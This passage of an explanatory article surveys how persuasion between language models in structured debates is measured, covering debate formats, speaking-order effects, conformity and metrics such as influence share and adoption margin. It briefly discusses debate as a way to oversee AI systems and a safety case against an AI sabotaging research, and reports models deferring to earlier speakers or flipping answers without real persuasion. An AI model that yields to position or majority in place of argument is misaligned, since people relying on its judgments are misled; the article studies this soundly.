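# Persuasion between language models in structured debate: how it is measured and what makes one agent win

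## Debates between language models and the claim that one agent persuaded another

A language model is a program that continues text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. To study persuasion between language models, researchers have two or more of them argue over a question and try to find out why one of them changed its answer. The cause could be a better argument, the other model's confident manner or supposed rank, or something unrelated to the message.

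A hypothetical debate shows the format used in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study of moral disagreements between models. A woman writes that she stayed away from her brother's wedding because he had refused to invite her partner, and that her family has not spoken to her since. Two instances of a model rate who is more to blame, from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the others). Both have middle-class personas. The first is a 60-year-old man from Nigeria, on the authoritarian right and highly conscientious, and it answers 2. The second is a 30-year-old woman from Brazil, on the libertarian left and very open to new experience, and it answers 4. Each reads the other's reasons, replies, and gives a new rating. The first argues that attending a wedding is a family duty that outranks a grievance. The second answers that the brother broke the family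 bond first by excluding her partner. In the second round the first model answers 4, and the debate stops because the ratings agree. Without agreement, it would have run for at most five rounds.

Each of the two models is an agent, meaning a language model that has a role and instructions and takes turns in a conversation. The man from Nigeria and the woman from Brazil are personas, identities that exist only in those instructions. The agent that tries to change the other's answer is the persuader, and the agent whose answer may change is the target, which many papers call the persuadee. In the wedding quarrel, each agent is both persuader and target, and only the outcome shows which one persuaded the other.

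The procedure behind "changed its answer" is simple. At every turn, a program sends the model the persona, the story and the debate so far, and asks whether it will update or retain its rating. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, accordingly define an agent as a randomised function *f* that takes a query *q* and a context *c* of past queries and outputs, and returns an output *o* = *f*(*q*, *c*). They count the target as persuaded when it first gives one label, then receives the same question with a message arguing for a different label, and switches to that label.

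This definition of persuasion requires less than the one used for people. The survey *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition, in which persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while the target remains free to choose. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the part about mental states applies to language models, so they count labels instead. The free-choice condition is also hard to apply, because an experimenter can set the target's stubbornness in its instructions.

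### Ratings, probabilities, traits and appeals

A five-point rating scale records partial changes in an agent's position that a yes-or-no question would miss, such as a move from 2 to 3. The rules for deciding whether such a change counts as persuasion differ between papers.

Some studies measure how probable a rating was as well as the rating itself. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so researchers with access to these probabilities can see how probable "4" was at the point where the rating belongs. They usually report the logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for certainty, about −0.7 for an even chance and about −2.3 for one chance in ten. Two agents that both write 4 can give it quite different probabilities, and a target can give its opponent's answer a higher probability than before without yet writing that answer. Papers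 often call this number confidence. It measures how strongly the model favours an answer given the preceding text, and a strongly favoured answer can still be wrong.

Many personas draw on the Big Five, psychologists' standard scheme for describing adult personality. Its dimensions are openness (imagination and appetite for new experience), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (trust and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Questionnaires measure these traits in people, whereas an agent's "high agreeableness" is a short paragraph describing the model as trusting, modest and sympathetic.

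To describe the arguments themselves, researchers often use Aristotle's three appeals. Ethos rests on the speaker's credibility ("I have raised four children and seen this before"), pathos on emotion ("think of her partner, reading that guest list"), and logos on reasoning ("he excluded her partner first, so her absence was a response"). One message can contain all three. In Liu and colleagues' study, another language model rated how strongly each appeal was present at every turn, so the scores describe the text of a message but don't measure its effect.

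### Four arrangements that all go by the name of debate

In the wedding quarrel, two agents try to convince each other. Each starts with a position it may give up, and no outsider judges the result. The researcher determines the winner afterwards by comparing each agent's last answer with its first. There may be no winner, because the agents can still disagree at the end or both settle on 3, where neither of them started.

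In a second arrangement, a persuader tries to convince a target, and only the target can change its position. Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, paired a "convincer" with a "skeptic" on climate change. The skeptic opened with a fixed line calling climate change a hoax, the convincer made one argument, and the skeptic replied. The skeptic then answered a fixed yes-or-no question about whether it was now convinced, and that answer decided the outcome. Zhao and colleagues reduced the exchange to a single message from persuader to target. On factual questions, they kept only the cases in which the target started with the right answer, so the persuader won by getting the target to abandon it.

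In a debate before a judge, each debater tries to persuade the judge rather than the other debater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules for a zero-sum version. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, Alice proposes Alaska for a holiday and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice says "wait, no, Hawaii" at her second turn, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. An agent therefore loses this game by giving up its position, which is the event researchers count in the wedding quarrel.

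Debates can be judged by formal rules as well as by people, and the choice changes what winning means. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) scored debates between humans and models on a British political topic both by formal rules of argumentation, which determine a logical winner, and by having crowd workers compare the speakers in pairs. A speaker can sound convincing to the crowd workers and still lose under the formal rules. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, notes that research on how easily models are persuaded has mostly covered exchanges between two parties.

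In the last arrangement, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, several agents revise their answers towards a joint one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three agents and two rounds. Each agent first solves the problem alone. A program then shows it the others' solutions and prompts it to update its response. The researcher checks the group's answer against an answer key rather than picking a winner, and no agent has a side to defend.

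A success rate of 60 per cent would mean something different in each of the four arrangements. In the quarrel, it might mean that an agent kept its first answer in 60 per cent of the debates that ended in agreement. With a persuader and a target, it would mean that 60 per cent of targets adopted the persuader's position. Before a judge, it would mean that a debater won 60 per cent of verdicts, where two equal debaters would each win 50 per cent. In the joint-answer procedure, it would mean that the group answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

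An average of these figures would be meaningless, because the same result can be good in one setup and bad in another. When a target changes its answer, the persuader has succeeded, but the change is a failure if the first answer was correct, and it may be the goal when a group is correcting a mistake. A finding about which persona "wins" therefore applies, at least initially, only to the setup that produced it.

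### From supervising AI to studying persuasion

In 2018, Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. They worried that these systems would come to give answers too complicated for a person to check, and suggested training two systems to point out the flaws in each other's answers. The proposal depended on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an open empirical question.

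They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle the problems in a class called NP when shown one answer with its supporting evidence. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters exchange a moderate number of moves, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a far larger class. Real debaters are not perfect, and language models of the time could not carry on such a debate, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits.

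*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines how debate training might support the argument that an AI system doing research inside a company would not sabotage it. That argument depends partly on showing that an agent good at the debate game is mostly honest.

Du and colleagues (2023) had a more immediate aim. They had several instances of a model read one another's work in the hope that they would catch arithmetic mistakes and invented facts. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes these two purposes as debate for oversight and debate for answer generation. Both use persuasion as a means to a good answer.

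Researchers soon began to study persuasion itself. Breum and colleagues' preprint appeared at the end of 2023. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had a "persuader agent" argue with a "base agent" over moral scenarios. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced automated tests of persuasive ability, including one in which a model rewrites an unpersuasive text as a persuasive one with the same meaning. Liu and colleagues added personas with several traits at once in 2025, and by 2026 researchers were asking what a changed answer is evidence of.

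### What a changed answer can mean

In the wedding quarrel, one agent changed its rating from 2 to 4 after reading a reply. The obvious explanation is that the reply made a good argument by pointing out that the brother had excluded the partner, which the agent had neglected in its first rating. If so, the agent should have stayed at 2 had the reply omitted that point or made a bad argument instead.

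An agent that changes its answer may have deferred to the speaker instead of being persuaded by the argument. If it was swayed by the speaker's title, good record or majority support, the same words from someone else would have had less effect. The agent may also have copied the "4" at the end of its opponent's message, and would have done so even if no reasons were given. Length, repetition and a confident tone could also change its answer while the reasoning contributes little.

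An agent that yields to everybody will also yield to a good argument, so its change of answer doesn't show that the speaker was persuasive. Du and colleagues described their models as relatively "agreeable" and suggested that this might come from training on instructions and human feedback. A persona can have a similar effect if its description tells the model to put others first.

Finally, the agent may have changed its rating because it was asked again. Models usually draw their words at random from the probabilities they compute, so a second request can produce a different rating even with no message in between. It also gives the model another chance to work through the case and notice its own mistakes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) account for this with a reflection control, in which agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's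 messages. Without such a comparison, researchers credit the persuader with changes that would have happened anyway.

The transcript does not establish whether one agent persuaded another. Liu and colleagues ask an agent that agrees with its opponent to explain why, so the transcript will contain a justification whatever caused the agent to change its position. Batra and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning need not describe the computation that produced its answer.

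An example in Du and colleagues' paper shows how hard it is to tell why an agent changed its answer. The agents must count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent first answers 225, changes to 560 after reading the other's solution, and then says that it has reviewed the solutions and agrees on 595. Its last message repeats the other agent's figures and shows no new arithmetic, so the text would look the same whether it had found its error or copied the total.

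Stated agreement is even weaker evidence of persuasion, because an agent can write that it strongly agrees without changing its answer. Qian therefore measures stated agreement separately from the agent's answer.

Even a study that rules out copying and repetition has to separate the persuader's skill from the listener's susceptibility. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. If a persuader succeeds in 70 per cent of cases, the listener's resistance is therefore 30 per cent, which could result from a strong persuader or a weak listener. To tell which, a researcher has to test the same persuader with other listeners and the same listener with other persuaders.

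## Setting up the debate: the question, the instructions and who speaks first

To run a debate like the wedding quarrel, a researcher must first choose a question, and that choice limits what they can conclude when an agent changes its answer.

### Questions with and without a right answer

Some studies use questions with an answer key. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. When an agent changes its answer about a character, the researcher can tell whether it corrected a mistake or made one.

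The answer key also makes persuasion harder to study. The agent that starts with the right answer has an advantage unrelated to its skill in arguing, because its claims hold up when the other agent checks them.

Moral and political questions remove that advantage. Qian chose opinion questions because agents have no reference answer to converge on, so any agreement has to come from the exchange. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel, and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. The posts were from early 2025, so the models had probably not seen the forum's verdicts in training.

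On such questions, nobody can say whether a changed answer is a better one. Models also may not find a question as balanced as people do. In its opening verdicts, GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator in 79 to 85 per cent of these dilemmas, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about half. An opponent defending the narrator would probably persuade GPT-4.1 more easily than the human disagreement suggests.

The number of permitted answers also affects what counts as persuasion. If there are only two, an agent that gives up its own answer has to adopt its opponent's, so an agent that only wavers is counted as persuaded. The Reddit forum has five verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "nobody is", so an agent can change its answer without adopting its opponent's.

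### Where the disagreement comes from

Liu and colleagues paired personas whose own first ratings conflicted, so the disagreement came from the agents themselves. Selecting for existing disagreement can rule out many questions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models agreed at once in 53 to 66 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the pair, which left between a third and a half to debate. Different pairs would disagree about different dilemmas, so their success rates are measured on different questions.

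Alternatively, the researcher can assign the positions, as Breum and colleagues did when they gave their skeptic a fixed opening line about climate change. Every question then produces a debate, and the researcher can swap the sides. But an agent that abandons an assigned position may only be returning to its own view. Suppose a model would blame the brother when asked alone, but its instructions make it start by blaming the sister. If it switches to blaming the brother during the debate, its opponent gets credit for persuading it of something it already believed.

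Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, took a middle approach. In one experiment, they asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same question 400 times and selected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers. This let them control how many agents started on each side while using answers the model had reached through its own reasoning.

Whichever method researchers use, they have to collect the starting answers under the same instructions as the debate. Asked alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the narrator of blame in about 27 per cent of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's dilemmas. In the opening round of a debate, before seeing any opponent's verdict, it did so in about 51 per cent. Its solo and opening verdicts matched in only 54 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 85 to 87 per cent for GPT-4.1. A researcher who used Gemini's solo answers as the starting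 point would mistake many of these differences for persuasion.

### Permission to change one's mind

The instructions usually include the goal of the debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told their agents to prioritize the correct verdict, and to change their verdict if necessary but not merely to reach agreement. They then tried a version that gave consensus the same weight as correctness, and another that told each agent to focus on convincing its opponent.

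Share of debates that ended without agreement, in per cent:

| Pair | Correctness first | Consensus weighted equally | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

Agents instructed to convince changed their verdicts less often, and more of their debates ended in disagreement. When the instructions gave consensus equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that agreement did not become more common as a result, but in their figures it did in both pairings with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's rate of changing its verdict rose the most but remained much lower than the other two models' rates. The wording of the instructions can thus shift every rate in a study without changing how the models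 rank.

When the researchers deleted the passage about goals, the models changed their verdicts as often as before. So leaving out any mention of changing one's mind may make little difference, at least for these models.

The wording of the request at each turn can also steer agents towards keeping or changing their answers. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) told agents to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and then asked, "can you give an updated answer?" An agent can still repeat its old answer, but the question favours a new one. Liu and colleagues offered agents both options.

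### When the debate stops

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ended a debate at the first agreement, as Liu and colleagues did, but set the limit at four rounds instead of five. A few extra rounds seem to matter little on questions with an answer key. Xu and colleagues always ran four rounds because accuracy and agreement had levelled off by the fourth in a pilot with 50 science questions. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one pass through each puzzle and two.

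A rule that stops the debate at the first agreement can matter a good deal when agents speak in turn. If the second speaker adopts the first speaker's verdict, the debate ends and the first speaker wins without answering any objections. When GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, though the two models agreed in only 66 per cent of dilemmas when they answered independently. In about a quarter of the dilemmas, GPT-4.1 probably gave up a verdict it would have reached alone, and the transcripts of those debates show no disagreement.

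A fixed number of rounds at least gives the first speaker a chance to change its answer, and it shows whether an agreement lasts. A researcher who records every agent's answer at every turn can still work out afterwards where an early stop would have ended the debate.

### A strong agent speaking first or last

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of speaking order by keeping the agents and questions the same and moving one agent to different positions in the order. Each team had two copies of a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small or Ministral 14B) and one stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash), for ten combinations. Working alone, the weaker models answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly on average and the stronger ones 62 per cent.

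The 798 multiple-choice questions came from four standard benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA contain graduate-level questions, and AQuA-RAT contains algebra word problems. The agents spoke one after another for four rounds, and each saw everything the others had written so far. The majority answer in the last round counted as the team's answer. The strong agent spoke first in every round in one condition and last in the other.

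The researchers also had each model answer every question alone. On around 45 per cent of the questions, the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the team ended on one of the two. The strong agent's influence share is the percentage of these debates that ended on its solo answer.

The strong agent's influence share rose from 58.8 per cent when it spoke last to 79.8 per cent when it spoke first. The team's accuracy rose much less, from 66.4 to 68.8 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant.

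| Benchmark | Influence share of strong agent, last → first (%) | Team accuracy, last → first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2 → 82.2 | 73.9 → 75.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6 → 74.8 | 58.6 → 60.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 45.2 → 81.1 | 49.3 → 54.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 73.3 → 81.4 | 84.0 → 85.5 |

The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 comparisons, which covered ten teams on four benchmarks, although the difference ranged from almost nothing to 59 points. Accuracy when the strong agent spoke first was higher in 30 of the comparisons, lower in eight and equal in two.

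Accuracy moved so little partly because a shift of 21 points within 45 per cent of the questions affects, by a rough calculation, only nine or ten questions in every hundred. For some of those, both answers were wrong, and for others the weak agents had been right. The gain in influence from speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points for each additional percentage point by which the strong model's solo accuracy exceeded the weak one's.

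One of their examples shows how a late speaker can lose. The question was which measurement determines the standard dimensions of a machine key, a small metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while the weak model chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, the two weak agents spoke first and both chose thickness. The strong agent then chose thickness too, on its first turn, and all three kept that answer to the end. Because the strong agent never gave its correct answer in the debate, the disagreement is visible only in the solo run.

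Xu and colleagues call the overall effect a first-speaker bias, but their design combines speaking late with facing a majority. A strong agent that speaks last has usually just read two matching answers from copies of the same model, while a weak agent that speaks second has read only one answer from the other side. Testing a team of two, or placing the strong agent in the middle, would help separate these influences. The researchers then tested whether personality instructions could offset the strong agent's disadvantage, but they did not vary the order further.

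### Speaking first and standing first in a prompt

Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their main experiment, ten agents each solved a problem independently. A program then put all ten solutions into a prompt (the text a model receives before it writes), and every agent read them and answered again. The researchers varied only the order of the solutions.

Correct solutions had more effect when they came last. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on logic problems was 41 per cent with the usual fixed order and 64 per cent with the correct solutions last. GPT-4o mini went from 87 to 90 per cent, and qwen-plus did not improve. One sentence in the paper attributes the best accuracy to putting correct solutions first, but this contradicts the paper's conclusion and is probably a slip. The experiment with 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers, which used three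 questions, showed that wrong answers also benefit from a late position.

The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Zhang and colleagues set the order after the agents had finished writing, so it could affect only how a model read fixed texts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the order affected what the agents wrote.

The question about machine keys shows the difference. If all three agents had answered independently, the prompt would have contained "thickness", "thickness" and "shaft diameter", with the correct answer in the favourable last position. In the actual debate, the strong agent read the other answers before writing its own, and "shaft diameter" never appeared. A debate in turns can have both effects at once, because the first speaker influences the later messages and the latest message is closest to where the next agent starts writing.

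How much speaking first helps depends on the opponent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested all speaking orders and estimated how much each model follows verdicts that others have already given in the same round. Each earlier verdict made GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict about nine times as high. The factor was about five for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03, practically no effect, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For DeepSeek-V3.2, each earlier verdict roughly halved the odds.

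When GPT-4.1 and the other agent gave their first verdicts at the same time, GPT-4.1 later abandoned its own in at most 3.1 per cent of dilemmas. When it spoke second, it readily adopted the other agent's verdict. Whether a researcher judged it stubborn or easily led would therefore depend on which format they used.

These models are now out of date, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once. Their results are still relevant to Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which every strong agent was a Gemini Flash model. If the later Gemini models follow earlier speakers as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, part of the strong agent's loss when it speaks last may be specific to Gemini models.

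Wu and colleagues also report that "debate order", the order in which the agents discussed the puzzle's characters, made no significant difference to accuracy. This result is little help in deciding which agent should speak first.

### A worked design for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether persona A persuades persona B more often than B persuades A, with the same model playing both. The personas debate a set of contested family quarrels and can give one of three answers: the narrator is more to blame, the others are more to blame, or both are equally to blame.

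Before any debate, the researcher asks each persona about each quarrel 20 times, using the debate's instructions. The researcher then selects 30 quarrels in which each persona sometimes blamed the narrator and sometimes the others, so that either persona can start on either side with an answer it really gave. The drawback is that the personas waver on these quarrels, so they will probably change their answers more often than on other questions.

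Each debate begins with both agents' starting answers in the prompt. The agents then take turns replying, three times each, and the debate always runs to its full length. The instructions let them keep or change their answers and don't make agreement a goal. At the end, each agent gives its final answer without seeing the other's.

The researcher runs every quarrel in eight versions, one for each combination of three choices: which persona replies first, which side persona A starts on, and whose starting answer comes first in the prompt. Each version runs three times, which gives 24 debates per quarrel and 720 in total.

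Varying who replies first helps separate the effect of persona from the effect of speaking order. Suppose that, of the debates that end on one side's starting answer, A wins 70 per cent when it replies first and 50 per cent when it replies second. A study in which A always replied first would report 70 per cent, while one in which A replied first in half the debates would report 60 per cent and an order effect of 20 points.

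Swapping the sides controls for one position being easier to defend than the other. If A wins 80 per cent of debates when it blames the others and 40 per cent when it blames the narrator, its average is again 60 per cent, but most of its advantage in the first case came from the position. If A had always blamed the others, the researcher would have attributed all of that advantage to the persona.

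Changing the position of the starting answers guards against the effect that Zhang and colleagues found. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a group of judges read one another's arguments, and the researchers took a similar precaution by reversing the order of the arguments from the first round to the second.

The repeated runs show how much a result depends on the random choice of words. Xu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. This makes results more reproducible, but a single run per question cannot show how easily the outcome could have changed. With three runs, the researcher can see whether A wins every time or only once.

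The 24 debates about each quarrel share the same story, so they are not independent evidence. The researcher should average them first and compare 30 quarrels. Otherwise, a few lopsided stories could make a small difference look certain. All 720 debates also use a single model. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reacted very differently to an earlier speaker, so the researcher would need to repeat the study with at least one other model before attributing the result to the personas.

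## Measuring who persuaded whom

After the last debate, the researcher has each agent's starting answer and final answer. Several measures turn these answers into a persuasion score, and they can rank the same two personas in opposite orders.

### Counting how debates end

Suppose an agent takes part in *N* debates, always against an opponent whose starting answer differs from its own. In *W* of them, both end on the agent's starting answer, so the agent has persuaded its opponent. In *L*, both end on the opponent's starting answer. In *T*, they agree on a third answer, as when agents that started at 2 and 4 both settle on 3. In the rest, they never agree.

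| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rate | (*W* + *L* + *T*) / *N* | Share of debates that end in agreement |
| Self-alignment rate | *W* / (*W* + *L* + *T*) | Share of agreements that land on the agent's starting answer |
| Conversion rate | *W* / *N* | Share of all debates in which the opponent adopts the agent's starting answer |
| Influence share | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | Agent's share of the debates that end on one side's starting answer |

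The conversion rate is the consensus rate multiplied by the self-alignment rate.

The consensus rate is measured for a pair of agents and doesn't show which one persuaded the other. If two agents debate each other 100 times and agree in 60 of the debates, both have a consensus rate of 60 per cent, even if the same agent gave way all 60 times. A single persona's rate can only be an average over its opponents, and it can be high because the opponents give way or because the persona does.

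The consensus rate also depends on what counts as agreement. Liu and colleagues define consensus as identical answers, but they also write that a debate stops once the two ratings are "similar". If a 4 and a 5 counted as agreement, the rate would rise without either agent adopting the other's answer.

The self-alignment rate records which agent conceded, but it excludes debates that end without agreement. If an agent reaches agreement in only one of 100 debates, and that agreement is on its own starting answer, its self-alignment rate is 100 per cent. The measure favours stubborn agents because most of their agreements happen when the opponent concedes.

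The conversion rate covers all debates but counts a draw as a defeat. An agent that converts 30 opponents and gives in to the other 70 has the same conversion rate as one that converts 30 and never changes its own answer.

Influence share leaves out compromises as well as disagreements. An agent with 20 wins, 10 losses and 30 compromises has an influence share of 67 per cent and a self-alignment rate of 33 per cent.

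Xu and colleagues applied influence share to teams of three. They used the models' solo answers as starting answers because, when agents speak in turn, every answer after the first may already reflect what earlier speakers wrote. In their experiments, the measure left out more than half of the questions. It can also credit an agent with an answer that its teammates reached on their own.

### A worked example

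In this invented example, personas O and S each debate other personas 100 times. In each debate, the agents either agree on one side's starting answer or both keep their own.

| | Persona O | Persona S |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent adopts the persona's answer | 40 | 35 |
| Persona adopts the opponent's answer | 50 | 15 |
| No agreement | 10 | 50 |
| Consensus rate | 90% | 50% |
| Conversion rate | 40% | 35% |
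| Self-alignment rate | 44% | 70% |
| Persona ends where it began | 50% | 85% |

O leads on consensus and conversions, while S leads on self-alignment and on ending with the position it started with. The example has no compromises, so influence share equals self-alignment, and S leads on that too.

O's high consensus rate comes largely from its own concessions. It gave way in 50 of its 90 agreements. S reached agreement with far fewer opponents but won more than twice as many debates as it lost. O would therefore rank as the better persuader if a study reported only consensus, and S would if it reported only self-alignment.

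O's lead in conversions is also too small to rely on. If the debates were independent, the standard error of the five-point difference would be about seven points, so chance could easily produce it. The 26-point difference in self-alignment is about three times its standard error.

The last row counts every debate in which the persona kept its starting answer, whether or not the opponent came to share it. S persuaded nobody in 50 of its 85 successes by this measure. Two agents that ignored each other completely would both score 100 per cent. Readers have to check which of these measures a paper means by "winning". Liu and colleagues changed their definition of the term between versions of their paper.

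Together, the three counts at the top of the table describe both personas adequately, which no single row does. Readers can calculate every other row from these counts, but they cannot recover the counts from a consensus rate alone. A scale that allows compromises requires a fourth count.

### Changes that do not flip an answer

A target that moves from 2 to 3 after reading an argument for 4 has not adopted its opponent's answer, so the conversion rate records nothing. A researcher can instead measure how far the rating moved towards the opponent:

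change towards opponent = (final rating − first rating) × *d*

Here *d* is +1 if the opponent started higher on the scale and −1 if it started lower. The target that moved from 2 to 3 scores +1. If it had moved from 2 to 1, away from its opponent, it would score −1. In the wedding quarrel, the first agent went from 2 to 4 and scores +2, while the second stayed at 4 and scores 0.

An average change of +1 can mean that every target moved one step, or that half moved two steps and half didn't move. The formula also treats all steps alike, although a move from 2 to 4 changes whom the agent blames more, while a move from 1 to 3 only makes it neutral. An agent that starts one step from its opponent has less room to move towards it than one that starts four steps away. Dividing the change by the starting distance corrects for this, but then a single step can count as complete persuasion.

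Choosing pairs of agents because their ratings conflict creates another problem. Some pairs conflict only because one agent happened to give an unusual rating. When the researcher asks again, that agent will tend to return to its usual rating, which is often closer to its opponent's. The two ratings can therefore move closer together on average even if neither agent reads anything the other wrote.

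Where researchers can read a model's probabilities, they can detect changes smaller than one step. Batra and colleagues use the adoption margin, which compares the target's previous answer *X* with the answer *Y* that its peer gave:

*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

To obtain the probabilities, they add the opening words of a final answer to the text the model has read and measure how likely the model is to write each option letter next. The margin is negative when the model favours its old answer, zero when both answers are equally probable, and positive when it favours its peer's.

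Suppose a target gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and its peer's answer 0.30. The margin is log(0.30/0.60), about −0.69. If the peer's message brings both probabilities to 0.45, the margin rises to zero. The message has removed the target's preference for its own answer, though the target may still write that answer.

The margin compares only the peer's answer with the target's own, so it can rise even when the peer's answer has not become more probable. If the target's own answer falls from 0.60 to 0.30 because a third answer has gained 0.30, the margin rises to zero while the peer's answer stays at 0.30. A large rise in the margin can also have little effect on which answer the target gives. When the peer's answer goes from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and the target's own answer has the remaining probability, the margin rises by about 2.3, but the target will still almost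 always keep its answer.

### Answers that change without an opponent

All these measures compare an answer before the debate with one after it, so they include changes that would have happened without the debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such changes are in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, even though they had identical instructions and a temperature of zero.

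For 1,040 of these, the researchers asked every agent again in three separate runs, each starting from the same first answers. Agents reconsidered alone in the first run, saw the others' answers in the second, and saw both the answers and the reasoning in the third. They changed their answers in 37 per cent of cases alone, 47 per cent after seeing the others' answers, and 51 per cent after seeing the reasoning too. Researchers with only the third run would have attributed all 51 per cent to debate.

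The second rate is about 10 percentage points higher than the first, and this difference estimates the effect of seeing other answers. Hao and colleagues also excluded every case in which the agent had changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers. In 29 per cent of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers.

Those 960 switches make up 18 per cent of all cases, nearly twice the 10 points from subtraction. The figures differ mainly because, in 581 cases, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw the others' answers. Subtraction deducts these cases from the switches, while the stricter count leaves them out.

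Some of the 960 switches probably happened by chance, since identical copies of the model disagreed even on their first answers. An agent that kept its answer in one solo run might have changed it in another. A second solo run would show how often this happens, and the researcher could subtract that rate from the 29 per cent.

Models differ too much in how often they change their answers on their own for researchers to reuse a rate from another study. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 9 per cent of its answers when researchers asked it to answer again, and 17 per cent when they told it to reconsider. The comparison run therefore needs to use the same model, questions and wording as the debate.

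Batra and colleagues built their study around such a comparison, using three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets): Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-it. In each debate, three copies of one model first answered alone. In every later round, each copy answered again after receiving the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses. The main debates had three of these later rounds, and 600 questions also went through twelve-round debates.

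The 2,400 questions cover three areas equally: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and whether to refuse unsafe requests. For 1,700, the researchers had a target answer or behaviour, so they could tell whether a change went towards or away from it. The other 700, which include moral trade-offs and policy questions, have no target, so a change there is only evidence of influence.

In their reflection control, each agent received the same message in every round with the other agents' responses removed, so it had as many chances to reconsider as a debating agent. The researchers report the effects of debate as differences between the debate and control conditions. They use this control as the baseline in their experiments on message content and group accuracy. In their experiments on the speaker's stated record and status, the baseline was the same message with no description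 of the speaker.

Removing the other agents' responses also shortens the prompt, and a debating agent might change its answer because the prompt is longer, regardless of its content. To test for such effects, researchers use neutral filler, text of about the same length that contains no argument. Batra and colleagues' filler was the sentence "Let me work through this carefully." repeated. In one experiment, they replaced the peers' messages with filler to see how much of the change in the adoption margin came from the messages' content.

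They also used filler to find out when an agent's new answer becomes predictable. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point where it had read the round's message but written nothing, and forced an immediate answer. They then compared that answer with the one the agent had eventually given.

| Model | Forced answer matched the later one, debate (%) | Same, reflection (%) |
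|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

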